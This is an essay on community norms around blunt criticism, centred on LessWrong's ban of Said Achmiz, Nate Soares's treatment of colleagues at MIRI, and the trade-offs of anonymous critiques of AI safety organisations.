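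Habryka says he would have banned Achmiz even if no prominent author had complained, because he had seen the effects himself. Davis answers that if those effects were bad enough to threaten the site, one would expect prominent authors to complain, so their complaints should count as evidence either way.

In *Which top authors did Said Achmiz drive away?* (Sting, 2025), a user proposed adding up the karma, or net votes, of authors who had left because of Achmiz. If their total exceeded his 17,000, that would be a strong argument for the ban. Sting found only one example, Sabien, and Habryka had said that Sabien's conflict with Achmiz played no substantial part in the decision. But authors who had left for good were unlikely to be there to answer. Karma is also a poor measure of a critic's value, because people may vote down a valid correction.

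Habryka's announcement had invited people who disagreed to write posts saying so. But he removed Sting's question from the site's listings and turned it into a comment on the announcement, because he didn't want to keep reopening the argument in separate posts. This is understandable, since he had already spent more than 60 hours on the announcement, but moving the question also made a challenge to his own decision harder to find.

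In *sunwillrise’s Shortform*, another user listed well-known authors who had been posting less and suspected that Achmiz had contributed at least a little. But people stop posting for many reasons, and one supposed farewell on the list was an April Fool's joke.

#### What the site may have lost

A user called philh, who had blocked Achmiz from some posts, often found him "incredibly annoying" but occasionally valuable for pointing out obvious problems that few others would mention. If Achmiz was one of the few people willing to do this, his absence could matter more than his share of the comments suggests.

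Davis goes further and argues that a site that bans Achmiz selects for people who don't care whether what they say is true. That seems too strong, because some authors who disliked Achmiz's comments may care a great deal about accuracy but prefer to get their corrections from someone else.

A harsh critic can also make it harder to notice other critics. Hoffman (2025) recalls in *Three Missing Cakes, or One Turbulent Critic?* that another reader had left a good comment on his teaching essay, and thinks Achmiz may have overshadowed it by taking up too much of his attention. Authors can ignore unhelpful critics in principle, but Hoffman says filtering comments takes effort and involves prejudging people. Even so, he called the ban "stupid" because he thought comments that protect popular mistakes do more harm and are much more common.

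### How to measure the effect on errors

Achmiz suggests counting, across every comment in which he asked for examples, how often somebody easily supplied them. If people usually did, he was probably wasting their time. If they seldom did, many of the claims he questioned may have been empty, though this is weak evidence because authors who find a questioner unpleasant may not reply even when they have examples.

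Examining the posts themselves would be better. LessWrong could choose 100 posts from the year before the ban and 100 from the year after, and ask expert reviewers who couldn't see the comments to list each post's serious errors and unclear claims. It could then count how many of these the commenters had caught and how many the authors had fixed.

Eight authors had already blocked Achmiz from their posts, so the ban had little direct effect on the comments they received. If, after the ban, commenters caught fewer errors on other authors' posts but not on posts by these eight, the ban would be a likely cause. But eight authors may not write enough posts for a reliable comparison, and authors who block critics may differ from others in other ways.

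The results could support both sides. Suppose that before the ban LessWrong had 100 posts a month with two errors each, and commenters caught half of the 200 errors. If the ban encouraged more people to write, there might be 120 posts with 240 errors. If commenters caught only 45% of them, they would catch 108 errors instead of 100, but miss 132 instead of 100. Habryka could point to the extra posts and corrections, and Davis to the extra errors that commenters missed.

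Vaniver, a board member of the organisation that runs LessWrong, thinks the two sides disagree about how much weight a culture should give to harms such as hurt feelings. He argues that the Royal Society, a scientific academy, succeeded partly because it took manners seriously, which kept people attending meetings and supplying data. In his view, Davis and Achmiz give some of these harms no weight. An audit could show how many errors the site was accepting in exchange for a more pleasant discussion, though not how much anyone's feelings matter.

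### Nate Soares and his colleagues

An author who disliked Achmiz's questions could block him or stop posting. Staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, could not avoid Nate Soares in these ways, as he was its executive director for most of the period they described.

Thomas Kwa joined a small research team at MIRI in September 2022. He writes in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Kwa, 2023) that Soares mentored the team loosely, talking with them for about four hours a day during one week in every six. Others responded by describing their own experiences with Soares.

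Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, wrote in *Related Discussion from Thomas Kwa’s MIRI Research Experience* that a conversation with Soares had felt like being bulldozed, and that it "punctured my excitement for doing alignment theory". Soares later said he regretted the conversation and not having warned Turner about his style. It is unclear from Turner's account whether Soares's criticisms of his ideas were correct. If they were, a gentler conversation might have corrected the same errors without discouraging Turner.

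In the same discussion, KurtB, a former contractor who did office work at MIRI from September 2017 to June 2018, said Soares was "mean and scary" towards operations staff. He said Soares had angrily asked him where the soy sauce was, or why they had ordered from a restaurant Soares disliked. Arguments for blunt criticism of ideas don't apply to the behaviour he described, because nobody was trying to find an error in an argument about AI.

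Soares apologised to KurtB and said the incidents sounded accurate but lacked some context. He said he hadn't meant to make KurtB feel bad, and that he had improved a little but had not solved the problem. He didn't remember becoming frustrated in the same way with Kwa's team, which he took as evidence of improvement. He thought conversations like the one with Turner went wrong because each person broke rules the other considered basic, but he accepted more of the responsibility because he was senior.

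KurtB described these incidents publicly about five years after he left. As Soares understood it, KurtB had been unsure at the time whether he should talk about his worries, partly because he thought Soares's work might be important. Staff may be especially likely to keep quiet about concerns at an organisation that considers its mission urgent, since they can persuade themselves that complaining would do more harm than the behaviour itself.

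Some commenters thought unusually productive people are worth having even when they are rude. Others asked why someone would have to think less well to be more polite. Another pointed out that if a director has to avoid most conversations, and MIRI has to hire people partly for their ability to tolerate him, he and MIRI will both hear from fewer people who might notice a mistake.

MIRI later announced a policy on the problem. A representative who signed as Lisa wrote that Soares's exceptional skills didn't excuse his behaviour, and that he cared deeply about his colleagues. She acknowledged that the policy was vague, but hoped staff would find it easier to raise a problem if they could point to a written clause.

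#### Whether a warning is enough

Turner argued that people who don't follow ordinary standards of courtesy should at least say so beforehand. After they talked in July 2022, Soares acknowledged to Turner that he should give his list of warnings to anyone who asked to discuss their research with him. But he didn't warn most of Kwa's team himself. He had told Vivek Hebbar, who led the team, about the drawbacks of working with him, and assumed Hebbar would tell the people he hired. Soares hadn't expected to work closely with them, and his involvement grew so gradually that nothing prompted him to warn them. One team member said he didn't become fully aware of the problem until December.

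Soares then wrote a guide to communicating with him, which he finished around February 2023. It described ways a conversation might go wrong and offered alternatives that people could ask for. By his account, nobody ever asked for one, though it sometimes helped when he noticed his own frustration and suggested a change himself. He concluded that sharing the guide helped less than he had hoped.

This is only one person's account of one guide, but there is an obvious explanation. Asking a senior researcher to change how he is talking means criticising him during a difficult conversation, which a junior researcher may be afraid to do. The senior researcher could make this easier by stopping every half hour to ask whether to continue in the same way.

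Critics can still help people interpret their criticism by explaining their tone. Falkovich's opinion of Achmiz improved when Achmiz said he was disagreeable on purpose, because Falkovich no longer took the criticism as a sign of dislike. But Falkovich was an author on a forum, and Achmiz had no power over his job.

Warnings also affect who joins a team. Suppose ten researchers would each have a 15% chance of noticing a flaw in a director's plan. If all ten joined and felt free to speak, there would be an 80% chance that at least one reported it. If a warning led four to turn down the job, the chance would fall to 62%. If all ten joined without a warning and five became too intimidated to speak, it would fall to 56%. Warning researchers is therefore better than letting them find out after they join, provided that those who accept the job do speak up, but a director whom all ten felt free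 to challenge would be better still.

### Unsigned criticism

Some critics avoid consequences by withholding their names. In 2023, a group calling itself Omega published critiques of Redwood Research and Conjecture, two AI safety organisations, on the Effective Altruism Forum. Its members said they would have liked to sign the critiques but thought it would be professionally unwise. Among other things, they criticised Redwood for having too few senior researchers with experience in machine learning. Both organisations replied publicly.

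A reader can check a claim like that against a staff list, no matter who makes the claim. An anonymous claim about how managers treat people is harder to judge, because the reader can't tell whether the critic worked at the organisation, competes for the same funding or was refused a job. Anonymous critics therefore have a reason to focus on faults that documents can prove, even if other faults matter more.

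Anonymity may also make critics harsher, because their reputations aren't at stake, or more restrained, because they want strangers to trust an unsigned document. The organisation's reply is also less useful if the organisation can't ask the critics what they saw. A trusted intermediary who knows the critics' names could confirm where they worked, pass on questions and tell readers about any conflict of interest.
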